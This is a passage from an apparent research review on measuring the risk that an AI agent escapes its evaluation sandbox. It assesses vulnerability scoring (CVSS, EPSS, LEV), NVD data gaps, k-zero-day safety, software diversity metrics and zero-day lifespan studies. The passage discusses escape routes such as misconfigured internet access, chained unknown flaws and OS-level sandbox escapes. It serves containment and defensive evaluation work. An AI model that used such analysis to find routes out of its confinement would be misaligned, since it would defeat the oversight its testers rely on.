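In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that had not been exploited, a method medical researchers had used to link smoking with lung cancer. They checked whether high CVSS scores were more common among the exploited vulnerabilities, and concluded that fixing flaws because of a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A published demonstration of an exploit was a significantly better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on the black market was the best they examined.

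FIRST has published figures that support the same conclusion. In one 30-day period in late 2023, it counted about 139,000 scored vulnerabilities, of which fewer than 4,000 showed signs of exploitation. About 57% of all the vulnerabilities had a CVSS score of 7 or more. This group included 82% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but only about 4% of the group was exploited.

These results concern which flaws criminals choose to exploit, but a component metric can instead describe how often an attempt succeeds, so the results alone do not refute the use of CVSS in attack graphs. Criminals may ignore a flaw that is easy to exploit because few companies run the software. The results count more directly against Wang and colleagues' interpretation of a component metric as the fraction of attackers who can and will use the exploit.

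Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) came closer to testing the metrics themselves in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*. They used network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants to work out how long each of 34 successful attacks took. They then calculated 18 metrics that combine the CVSS scores of a machine's vulnerabilities, and checked how closely each tracked the time to compromise.

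CVSS data alone did not accurately indicate how long an attacker needed. Metrics that used more of the data did better, and those that considered every vulnerability were more promising than those that considered only the most severe one. This somewhat supports methods that combine many vulnerabilities, as attack graphs do. However, the sample contains only successful attacks, so it can't show whether the metrics distinguish systems that would be compromised from those that wouldn't.

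### Flaws in isolation and flaws without scores

Analysts give each vulnerability its own CVSS score. Cheng (2011), in *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Network Security Metric through Combining CVSS Base Scores*, points out that CVSS mainly ranks flaws and does not measure the security of a whole network. The average or maximum of the scores can be misleading, because one exploit may make another possible. An attack graph records this kind of link, but Cheng argues that two flaws can also depend on each other in ways the graph leaves out, and that earlier methods ignored these dependencies or handled them arbitrarily.

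Cheng addresses this by working with the individual ratings, where an analyst can see what an earlier exploit has changed. If the first exploit gives the attacker a login that the second requires, for example, the analyst can change the second exploit's rating for that requirement and recalculate its score. Cheng also separates probability from effort and skill. Effort adds up over a path, while the skill an attacker needs depends on the hardest step. Simulations supported the method, but Cheng did not compare its results with real attacks.

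A zero-day vulnerability has no CVSS score because nobody has reported it. Configuration mistakes usually have none either, since the CVE catalogue covers flaws in products, not how an organisation sets them up. The internet connection that Anthropic's testers left open by mistake would not have appeared in any list of scores. An analyst using a score-based method must invent a probability for such a step or leave it out, which amounts to setting the probability to 0.

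### The case for using scores anyway

Most participants in the online survey knew about CVSS's weaknesses and still considered it useful. Its defenders usually argue that a score can help someone decide what to fix first without being a true probability.

This defence has some merit. Mell and colleagues' test shows that the scores rank severity much as experts would. Homer and colleagues' point that a large difference between repairs can remain even with imprecise inputs also applies here.

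But ranking flaws by severity is different from ranking them by likelihood, as the flaws scored 9.8 and 5.3 illustrate. Also, no ranking shows whether an agent will escape in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

### EPSS

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Unlike CVSS, it estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a known vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST updates the scores daily, using a statistical model trained on past exploitation to identify which features of a vulnerability tend to precede an attack.

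GitHub (2024), which shows EPSS scores in its security database, gives the example of a flaw with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. This means the flaw has about a 91% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, and 95% of other vulnerabilities have a lower chance. The percentile only ranks flaws against one another, so an analyst who needs a probability has to use the score.

In FIRST's figures from late 2023, fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10% would have meant fixing 2.7% of all vulnerabilities. This group contained 63% of the exploited flaws, and about two-thirds of the flaws in it were exploited. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would have covered more of the exploited flaws, but it would have meant fixing about twenty times as many flaws in total.

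The model has changed since then. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that by the release of version 4 in March 2025, the model's developers had evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. Version 5 followed in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that generates the scores, describes it as a 23% improvement on version 4.

An EPSS score is still the wrong probability for a step in an attack graph. It is based on exploitation attempts, whether or not they succeed, so a score of 0.9 means that somebody will very probably try the exploit, not that it will work nine times in ten. The score also depends on which flaws criminals find worth exploiting. They may have little use for a flaw that only helps someone who already has an account on the machine, so its score could be low even though an agent with a shell in a sandbox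 might have no better way out.

### Known and likely exploited vulnerabilities

Lists of exploited vulnerabilities record past attacks rather than predict future ones. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA lists a flaw if it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it. A listing is valuable to a tester because it proves that an exploit exists, but it doesn't show how often the exploit works. Absence from the list proves very little, because attackers may have used a flaw without CISA finding out.

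Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, propose a metric to fill this gap. The metric, LEV, estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw at some time in the past. It combines the flaw's old EPSS scores, taking one for each 30-day period since the first score:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ).

If the last period is incomplete, its score counts in proportion to its length. The formula applies the OR rule for attack graphs to time periods instead of exploits, and it also assumes independence. A low monthly chance can add up to a substantial one. For example, a flaw with an EPSS score of 0.05 in each of twelve periods would have an LEV of at least 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46.

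The result is a lower bound because EPSS tends to give low values to flaws that attackers have already exploited. CyberMaterial's *NIST CISA New Metric Predicts Exploit Risk* describes this as a systematic underestimate. LEV could help correct such scores and estimate how many flaws are missing from a list like KEV. Mell and Spring acknowledge that someone still has to measure its performance, which would require data from industry.

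The measures answer different questions, and the last row of the table shows what a tester would need:

| Measure | What it describes | Attacker | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How severe the flaw is | Anyone with full knowledge of the flaw | A reasonable worst case | None |
| EPSS | The chance of an observed attempt to exploit the flaw | Anyone | Anywhere | The next 30 days |
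| KEV | Whether there is evidence of exploitation | Anyone | Anywhere | The past |
| LEV | The chance that exploitation has occurred | Anyone | Anywhere | Since the first EPSS score |
| Component metric for containment | The chance that the exploit succeeds once its conditions hold | One agent with a given budget and instructions | One evaluation environment | One run |

No simple correction converts any of the first four rows into the last. For example, a tester can't divide an EPSS score by the number of attackers, because the score contains no information about how often each of them succeeds. The public measures can still help testers decide which flaws in an environment to examine first.

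The Software Engineering Institute has moved away from a single score. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees to choose a response to each vulnerability. This suits an organisation deciding how quickly to install a patch, but it doesn't supply the number that a probabilistic attack graph needs.

### The state of vulnerability data in 2026

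All of these methods depend on public records, and the main US source can't keep up with the number of new vulnerabilities. The National Vulnerability Database copies each new CVE record, and its analysts used to add a severity score, a list of affected products and other details. NIST (2026), which runs the database, reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The number of new CVEs has kept growing, and Abdullahi (2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

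Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added details only to priority records. SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* lists three priority groups: flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can ask NIST to analyse a particular flaw, and NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some serious ones.

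NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has supplied one. That organisation is often the software's maker, which may know the flaw best. But scorers often disagree, and these records no longer routinely get a second score for comparison.

A missing detail can matter more to an attack graph than an inaccurate score. MulVAL's original design took the effects of each flaw from NIST's database. If a flaw's effects are missing, the rule for exploiting it can't apply, and the graph omits any path that depends on that exploit. An evaluation environment that uses less common software is more likely to include flaws outside the priority groups.

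Some vulnerability records describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog investigated 55 vulnerabilities from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake flaws still reached the national database, and one received the maximum score of 10. An attack graph that included such a record would contain a path no attacker could follow.

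Other flaws are public but have no record in the CVE list. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these on 5 October 2026. Each had an identifier and a public announcement, and some had a working exploit, but tools that rely on the list could not find them.

In August, NIST asked for advice on modernising its vulnerability database and making more use of automation (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a plan for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Better records would make attack graphs more complete, but testers could not use them to determine how often a particular agent can exploit the flaws in those graphs.

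## Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

Because zero-day vulnerabilities have no severity scores, some researchers instead count how many unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a target. An analyst can do this without estimating how likely any flaw is, even for a network with no known vulnerabilities.

### Invented bugs in MulVAL

Ou and colleagues built a simple version of this idea into MulVAL in 2005. They wanted an administrator to be able to check whether a network would stay secure if two new security advisories arrived tomorrow. To do this, MulVAL adds hypothetical bugs to its facts and checks whether the attacker can then do anything the policy prohibits.

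A hypothetical bug is one more Datalog fact. For example, `bugHyp(webServer, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation)` means that the web server's httpd program has a flaw that a remote attacker can exploit to gain privileges. Two short rules convert this fact into the ones that a scanner and a vulnerability database would normally supply, so the attack rules don't have to change.

To test for two bugs, MulVAL goes through every pair of programs and assumes that each program in the pair has a bug on every machine that runs it. It reports any pair of bugs that breaks the policy. If no pair does, the network can withstand any two bugs of this kind.

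The running time rises quickly with the number of hypothetical bugs. With 20 programs, there are 20 ways to place one bug, 190 ways to place two, and 1,140 ways to place three. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 programs, the analysis took 12 seconds for one bug and 273 seconds for two. Ou and colleagues considered the slowdown acceptable because an administrator can run the analysis before anyone has found a real bug.

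Each run tests whether the policy holds for the number of bugs the administrator chose. An administrator could try one bug, then two, and so on until the policy fails. A later metric, k-zero-day safety, measures security by much the same number.

### The definition of k-zero-day safety

*k-Zero Day Safety*, a 2010 paper by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, counts the unknown flaws an attacker would need, because it accepts that the likelihood of an unknown flaw can't be measured. The paper responded to critics who believed that nobody could measure the risk from unknown flaws. They argued that software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults and that the process of finding them seems chaotic. Existing scores also rate how hard it is to exploit a known flaw, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a new one.

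Their model of a network has four parts:

- the machines, including firewalls and other network devices, since an attacker may take over those too;
- the services on each machine;
- the privileges that someone can have on each machine;
- the connections between machines.

The model includes connections and services that a firewall currently blocks, because an attacker who defeats the firewall could open them. It leaves out programs that only someone already on the machine can attack. A complete list of those programs isn't feasible, because an attacker with access to the machine may install more.

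Since an analyst knows nothing specific about unknown flaws, the analyst gives them all the same general properties. In the exploit (vₛ, h, h′), the attacker uses machine h to attack an unknown flaw in service s on machine h′. This requires that h′ runs the service, that h can connect to h′, and that the attacker already has some privilege on h. If the exploit succeeds, the attacker gains the service's privileges. A second type of exploit, (vₚ, h, h), raises the attacker from a service's privileges to a higher privilege p on the same machine.

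In the model, each service has one unknown flaw, and an attacker who discovers it can break into every copy of that service. A real service might have several, but assuming only one keeps the number of flaws an attacker needs low, which is the cautious choice.

The analyst combines these exploits with those of known vulnerabilities to form a zero-day attack graph. Known exploits add nothing to the count. Configuration mistakes and trust between machines can also let an attacker advance without adding to it. The internet connection that Anthropic's testers left open by mistake would have made the count zero, but only if the analyst had known about it.

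Two exploits count as one if they use the same flaw, as when an attacker breaks into ssh on two machines. Taking over a service and then gaining a higher privilege also count as one if nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine, because the attacker gains the privilege immediately. If the service is isolated, for which Wang and colleagues give sandboxes and virtual machines as examples, the step to the higher privilege counts as another flaw.

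Formally, e₁ ≡ᵥ e₂ means that two exploits count as one. For a sequence of exploits q, k0d(q) is the size of the largest set of unknown-flaw exploits in q in which no two are related by ≡ᵥ. If seq(a) is the set of all attack sequences that lead to the target a, then

k = k0d(a) = min { k0d(q) : q ∈ seq(a) }.

The number k is how many unknown flaws an attacker needs to reach the target if they choose the sequence that requires the fewest. If known vulnerabilities are enough, k is 0. An ordinary attack graph therefore shows only whether k is greater than 0.

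For a network with several targets, Wang and colleagues average the values of k, weighted by how valuable each target is. The average can hide a weak point. Two equally valuable targets with k values of 0 and 4 have an average of 2, although an attacker can reach the first without any unknown flaws.

### Two firewall policies

The paper's main example has an attacker on the internet and two machines behind a firewall. Machine 1 runs a web service and ssh, and machine 2 runs only ssh. The firewall lets outsiders contact machine 1 but not machine 2. The attacker wants full privileges on machine 2.

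Machine 1 also has its own packet filter, iptables, for which the administrator can choose between two policies. Policy 1 keeps the default settings, which accept every request. Policy 2 allows only certain addresses, not including the attacker's, to contact ssh on machine 1.

None of the services has a known vulnerability, so an ordinary attack graph contains no path to machine 2 under either policy. Policy 1 seems preferable because it takes no work and lets staff connect from anywhere. The count of unknown flaws gives a different result:

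| Route to machine 2 | Flaws needed under policy 1 | Flaws needed under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web service on machine 1, then ssh on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ssh on machine 1, then ssh on machine 2 | 1 | 2, because the attacker must first defeat the packet filter |
| Main firewall, then ssh on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k (the lowest value) | 1 | 2 |

Under policy 1, an attacker who finds one flaw in ssh can use it twice. Policy 2 adds a different program to that route, which raises k to 2. Isolating ssh better on machine 2, so that a break-in no longer gives full privileges directly, would raise k by one more.

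Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge in a longer version of the 2010 paper that the example is simplified. For example, the two copies of ssh might not share a flaw, and an insider might already have privileges on one of the machines. The general model can represent both possibilities, but the analyst has to decide which apply.

### Why k is hard to compute

The direct way to find k is to work backwards from the target. The analyst writes a logical formula for the ways of reaching it, then expands the formula into a list of minimal sets of exploits that together let an attacker reach the target. The lowest number of distinct flaws in any of these sets is k.

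The list can double with each choice between two exploits, so an attack with 30 such choices has 2³⁰, or about a billion, alternatives.

A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. Wang and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem already known to be NP-hard, finding the attack with the fewest exploits in an ordinary attack graph. They insert a different unknown flaw before each known exploit, so the number of unknown flaws in an attack equals its number of exploits. Any fast method for finding k would therefore also solve the older problem quickly.

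Checking whether k reaches a fixed value is easier than finding its exact value. An administrator may need to know only that every attack requires at least three unknown flaws, even if the true number is higher. The program searches forward from the attacker's starting point, using all known exploits without counting them toward k and adding one unknown-flaw exploit at a time. It abandons a branch once it contains the chosen number of distinct flaws. If a branch reaches the target before that, the network fails the test.

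The time required is proportional to |C| × |E₁|² × |E₀|ˡ, where C is the set of conditions, E₁ is the set of known exploits, E₀ is the set of unknown-flaw exploits, and l is the length of the longest sequence the search may have to follow. Wang and colleagues describe this as polynomial when k is constant. However, l can be larger than k, because an attacker can reuse one flaw on many machines without raising the count.

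The 2014 journal article by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, which has the same main title, adds a faster method for cases where an attacker uses each machine mainly as a stepping stone to the next and related flaws are on the same machine or in the same small group of machines. The problem then resembles finding the shortest route on a map, and the running time grows roughly with |H|⁴ × |E₀|, where H is the set of machines.

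### Bounds on k for large networks

All of these methods assume that the analyst already has the complete attack graph, which may be too large to build. In 2013, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, removed this assumption by building only the parts of the graph that the calculation needs. Their procedure has three stages:

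1. Check whether k is at least some minimum that the administrator considers acceptable. The program drops every path that already contains that many distinct flaws. If the network fails the check, the administrator strengthens it and starts again.
2. Estimate an upper bound on k. At each step, the program keeps only a few of the most promising partial paths, so it finds a way to the target quickly but may miss the way that needs the fewest flaws.
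3. If the upper bound is small enough, calculate k exactly. The program reuses the partial graph and ignores paths with more flaws than the upper bound.

The first stage took about 20 seconds on a graph with 80,000 nodes, and the program usually built less than half of the graph. The second stage could finish in under 20 seconds on a graph with almost 90,000 nodes, but keeping more paths at each step slowed it considerably.

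When the algorithm kept only one path at each step, the upper bound was about 1.4 times the true value of k on average. Albanese and colleagues could measure this only on graphs of 7 to 341 nodes, because they had to find the true value by brute force. Keeping more paths improved accuracy, and larger graphs tended to give better results.

An upper bound is risky for containment because it can make a network look harder to break into than it is. In Albanese and colleagues' example of the two machines behind a firewall, without the extra packet filter, the second stage can return 2 unknown flaws when the true value is 1. An administrator who relied on that result would see no reason to add the filter. The first stage doesn't have this problem because it searches every path up to the chosen limit.

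### Security measures that fail to raise k

The 2014 article applies the metric to several small networks, where some popular security measures do not help. In one network, three web servers run the same software and can all contact a fourth machine, which runs ssh and is the attacker's target. Installing different software on each web server does not help there, even though it would prevent a single flaw from opening all three.

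But an attacker needs only one of the web servers. The shortest attack uses one flaw in a web server and one in ssh, so k is 2 whether or not the three servers run the same software.

In another network, an attacker wants to destroy a file server's data, and the administrator considers adding a backup server. The attacker would then have to take over both servers. Without the backup, k is 2. Wang and colleagues compare three places for it:

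| Place for the backup server | k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the original | 2 | The same file-sharing flaw opens both servers |
| Behind a web server with a known vulnerability, with access to the original | 1 | The attacker reaches the backup without an unknown flaw, then uses the file-sharing flaw on both servers |
| Behind a different server with no known vulnerability | 3 | The attacker needs an extra flaw to reach the backup |

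The second place makes the data less safe than having no backup, because the backup gives the attacker a new way to reach the original.

In a third example, an administrator's machine runs a forgotten remote shell service. Firewalls separate the machine from the attacker, so an ordinary attack graph would treat the service as irrelevant. But if the service has a known vulnerability, an attacker who has already defeated one firewall can use it to avoid another, and k falls from 4 to 3. An analyst therefore can't simply add unknown flaws to a finished attack graph, because the program that built the graph may have discarded known exploits that no attacker could reach without using an unknown flaw.

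### Measuring diversity

The value of k depends heavily on how varied the software is. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang and colleagues measure this with a ratio that they call effective diversity:

(k − k_min) / (k_max − k_min).

The lowest possible value, k_min, is the value of k if all services share one flaw, and k_max is the value if every flaw is different. A ratio of 1 means that more variety would not raise k.

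*Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) developed the idea into three metrics. *Network Diversity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) revised and extended them.

The first metric, d₁, comes from ecology, where researchers measure the variety of species in a habitat. A simple count of the types of software would treat a network with two copies each of two programs the same as a network with one copy of the first and three of the second. Ecologists correct for this with an effective number of species, which is lower when some species are much more common than others. If pᵢ is the share of copies that belong to type i, the effective number is

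r = 1 / (p₁^p₁ × p₂^p₂ × … × pₘ^pₘ),

and d₁ is r divided by the total number of copies. The evenly divided network has an effective number of 2, and the uneven one about 1.75.

The metric can also allow for partial similarity between programs. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the Chrome browser from January 2015. Versions from two development branches, released within minutes of each other, differed in more than 9,000 files, but 87.5% of the files and about 94% of the lines were the same. Two versions of a program may therefore share many unknown flaws.

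But d₁ doesn't reflect how an attacker moves through the network. If several web servers run different software but share files, malware that infects one can spread to the others through those files.

The second metric, d₂, takes the attacker's paths into account. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has six paths to the target:

| Services the attacker exploits, in order | Steps | Distinct services |
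|---|---|---|
| Web, ssh, remote shell | 3 | 3 |
| Web, ssh, web | 3 | 2 |
| Web, web, ssh, remote shell | 4 | 3 |
| Web, web, ssh, web | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall, web, ssh, remote shell | 4 | 4 |
| Firewall, web, ssh, web | 4 | 3 |

The metric d₂ divides the lowest number of distinct services on any path by the lowest number of steps on any path, which gives 2/3. An attacker currently needs two unknown flaws, but would need three if every service ran different software. Like k, d₂ is NP-hard to compute, so the researchers estimate it by keeping only the best few partial paths.

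### When more diversity makes an attack easier

Both k and d₂ depend on the easiest attack and ignore how many other attacks are possible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a partial picture. Their third metric, d₃, reintroduces probabilities using a Bayesian network.

They assume a probability of 0.08 that an attacker is able to exploit a given type of software. An attacker with that ability succeeds against each copy with probability 0.9. As in the Kansas State University study, the network has a node for the attacker's ability to exploit each type. The effect of diversity then depends on how two services fit into an attack:

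| What the attacker needs | Both services run the same software | The services run different software |
|---|---|---|
| Both services | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648 | 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 |
| Either service | 0.08 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0792 | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536 |

If the attacker has to exploit both services, running different software on them cuts the chance of success to about a tenth. If exploiting either is enough, different software almost doubles the chance, because the attacker has two opportunities to find a flaw. In the second case k stays at 1, so an administrator relying on the metric would not see that the change had increased the risk.

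The value of d₃ is the attacker's lowest probability of success under any choice of software, divided by the actual probability. It is about 0.1 when the attacker needs both services, so changing the software could reduce the probability to about a tenth of its current value. It is 1 when either service is enough, because the shared software already gives the lowest probability.

The figure of 0.08 is weak evidence for any of this. Zhang and colleagues used CVSS to rate an imaginary flaw that nobody has confirmed or repaired, and got a score of 0.8 out of 10. They converted that score to a probability and argued that it was reasonably low because the lowest score of any real flaw at the time was 1.7. This procedure doesn't measure how often attackers find unknown flaws. Using a ratio doesn't remove the problem, because doubling the 0.08 would double d₃ when the attacker needs both services.

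The researchers tested the three metrics only in simulations, using graphs they expanded from a few real networks. In one test, each simulated worm could exploit one to three types of software. Diversity protected more machines when the worms could reach only 10% of the possible exploits at the start than when they could reach half. It also worked better against worms than against targeted attackers, who the researchers assumed could exploit more types of software.

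### How much safer a larger k is

An analyst can rank two configurations by k without assigning a probability to any flaw, so the ranking doesn't depend on CVSS scores. This is useful when designing an environment.

The metric's main weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it treats all unknown flaws as equally likely. They note that this may be wrong for operating systems, for example, since people generally consider some more secure than others. A network that requires two flaws in carefully tested software could be safer than one that requires three flaws in hastily written programs, yet it would have a lower k and so be rated less safe. The researchers suggest weighting flaws by type, but that would require estimating their likelihood, which the metric was designed to avoid.

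The other weakness is that the flaws may not be independent. If they are, and an attacker has each of the k flaws with probability p, the chance of having all of them is pᵏ. Wang and colleagues note that the likelihood would then fall exponentially as k rises, but they don't assume independence. They claim only that an attacker is less likely to have a larger number of flaws available at the same time.

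This weaker claim is reasonable, but it leaves open how much protection comes from requiring an extra flaw. With p = 0.08, requiring a second, independent flaw reduces the chance of success from 0.08 to 0.0064. If an attacker who has the first flaw also has a 0.9 chance of having the second, the chance of success falls only to 0.072. In the extreme case where 8% of attackers could find a flaw in any software and the rest could find none, it would stay at 0.08 however large k was.

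Flaws can be dependent because two programs share code or because one attacker has the skill to find both. An analyst can record shared code with the relation ≡ᵥ, and the 2010 paper allows a probability to represent partial similarity. The relation doesn't cover an attacker's general skill. Dependence due to skill could be strong in an evaluation environment, because the same agent attempts every step.

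The metric covers only attacks that travel over a network connection to a vulnerable service. Wang and colleagues note that it misses time bombs, malicious code that waits on a machine and needs no connection. They also discuss the Stuxnet worm, which used four zero-day exploits to spread among Windows machines and reach industrial equipment. Three of the exploits fit the model, but the fourth used USB drives, and the model can represent it only as a mistake by a user. Stuxnet also shows that a well-prepared attacker can have exploits for several unknown flaws at once, so a k of 3 or 4 doesn't rule out an attack.

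The model also can't represent a fact as probably true, so a cautious analyst has to assume the worst about uncertain inputs, which lowers k. If the analyst assumes that any machine might have a malicious insider, k is 0 for every network and the metric can't distinguish between them. In an evaluation environment, the agent's starting privileges are at least known, because the testers choose them.

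These assumptions make a low k more informative than a high one. When k is 1, the analysis identifies a particular service whose failure would be enough to reach the target, and testers can examine it. A high k is reliable only if the model includes every route and the flaws are different. Two services that depend on the same library may share a flaw even though their names differ, and a connection missing from the model could mean that the true k is 0.

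Wang and colleagues had not tested whether networks with a higher k suffer fewer break-ins. They explain that a test would need both attack records and detailed configurations of the networks, which were hard to obtain. The Swedish exercise recorded both, but its teams used only publicly known exploits, so its data can't be used for this test.

The protection that a given k provides can also change while the network stays the same. Wang and colleagues write that a network needs a larger k when attackers have more unknown vulnerabilities available to them. A k that was high enough against people who rarely found such flaws may be too low against an agent that finds them often.

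## How likely a capable agent is to find and use an unknown flaw

An agent can escape through an unknown flaw only if the software around it contains a suitable one and the agent can find it and turn it into a working exploit before its budget runs out. The k-zero-day safety metric counts the unknown flaws that a path requires, but doesn't estimate how likely the agent is to have them. Researchers have estimated how many unknown flaws exist and how long they last, and more recently have measured how well AI agents exploit flaws. Most of this work wasn't designed to study containment, so it covers only part of what a tester needs to know.

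### How many unknown flaws exist

*Empirical Estimates and Observations of 0Day Vulnerabilities* (McQueen et al., 2009) estimated the number of flaws that at least one person had discovered but nobody had yet announced or patched. The estimate leaves out flaws that nobody has found, which can't be counted. Every announced flaw was secret for some time beforehand, so researchers who know how long flaws usually stay secret can work backwards from announcement dates to estimate how many were secret at a given time.

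These times come from two companies that buy flaws from independent researchers, report them to the software's maker and later publish the dates. For 491 flaws, an average of 132 days passed between the report to the maker and the public announcement. The times varied widely and roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve.

For each flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, the researchers drew a lifespan at random from this distribution and counted back from the publication date. They then added up how many flaws were secret on each day, and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions. In 2006, the worst year, about 2,500 secret flaws existed on any given day. A much simpler formula gave similar results:

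secret flaws ≈ flaws announced per day × average lifespan in days.

This estimate is probably low because people discover flaws before they report them. An unnamed research group supplied the true discovery dates of 15 flaws, which had stayed secret for 256 days on average. Using these lifespans raised the estimate for 2006 to about 4,500. McQueen and colleagues warn that 15 flaws are too few for much confidence and may not be typical.

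Both estimates leave out flaws that someone found but never reported, and flaws that nobody had found. An agent under test could discover a flaw that nobody had found, so more flaws are available to it than either estimate suggests. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth of that after thorough review. At those rates, a thoroughly reviewed program of a million lines would still contain between 30 and 2,000 bugs. Only some of these bugs would be vulnerabilities, and attackers could make practical use of only some of those.

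These totals don't show how many flaws are in a particular evaluation environment. The 2,500 flaws were spread over all the software in the database, while an environment may run only a few dozen programs. Dividing the total by the number of programs would also be misleading, because some programs are larger, older or more carefully checked than others.

### How long unknown flaws last

A flaw that stays secret for years can be present in an environment even if its testers install every patch on the day it is released. Three studies have measured how long flaws stay secret, with very different results.

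In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. They used records from the security company Symantec of files downloaded on 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploit known flaws, then searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploits was public, that was evidence of a zero-day attack.

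They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had known that 11 of them were used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure and averaged 312 days. One of the 18 was CVE-2008-4250, the Windows flaw that the Swedish teams later used to take over 24 machines. Before its disclosure, a worm used it to infect about 370,000 computers over more than two months without being detected.

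The method covered only Windows software and malicious program files, and it missed about eight known zero-day vulnerabilities a year. Attacks on flaws found near the start of the records may have begun earlier than the data shows, so Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds. In their original conference paper, *Before We Knew It*, they add that zero-day attacks are too rare for researchers to expect to see them in laboratory experiments.

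Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, studied a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit remained usable and publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw it used. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. No feature of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, reliably predicted how long its exploit would last.

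| Study | When the lifespan starts | When it ends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| McQueen and colleagues | Someone reports the flaw to the software's maker | Public announcement | 132 days |
| Bilge and Dumitras | The first known attack | Public disclosure | 312 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | The flaw becomes public or stops working | 6.9 years |

Much of the difference arises because the studies measured different things. A company that has received a report of a flaw is usually working on a patch, while a private group that wants to use a flaw has a strong reason to keep it secret. The longest figure is the most relevant to a fully patched environment, but it comes from a single group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND dataset small and potentially unrepresentative.

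Ablon and Bogart also calculated how often other people found and disclosed the same flaws. The median was 5.7% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. They suggest that the overlap may be small because flaws are so plentiful that two people searching the same software seldom find the same one, or because flaws are so hard to find that few people find any. Both could be true to some extent. If flaws are plentiful, an agent that searches long enough will probably find one, and removing a few of them will barely help contain it.

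After finding an exploitable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. It finished almost a third of its exploits within a week, but the slowest took 955 days. For these specialists, building an exploit was usually quick compared with the years it remained useful.

### Zero-day vulnerabilities used in attacks

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. The counts can change as investigators learn of earlier attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's earlier figures of 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023.

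These numbers cover only attacks that defenders detected and disclosed. They also exclude flaws that someone found but did not use, and the many failed searches. A steady count of 60 to 100 a year therefore can't show how likely a single attacker is to succeed. The count could stay the same even if attackers found many more flaws but hid their attacks better.

Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 flaws. Charrier and colleagues also examined escapes from browser sandboxes, which are meant to confine harmful web pages. All the escapes found in 2025 exploited parts of the operating system or the hardware underneath, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself, so a model of the sandbox alone would have missed them. Several of the year's attacks combined three or more vulnerabilities, as Stuxnet had.

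Charrier and colleagues expected that in 2026 AI would make it faster to find flaws and develop exploits, and would also help defenders find and patch flaws first. Because the count covers 2025, it can't show how far either prediction has come true.

### What ExploitGym measured

Several benchmarks now directly test how well agents find and use flaws. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents receive descriptions of 1,507 real vulnerabilities and try to write inputs that trigger them. An open-ended part has agents look for new flaws. Triggering a flaw may only crash a program, so it is an early step towards an exploit.

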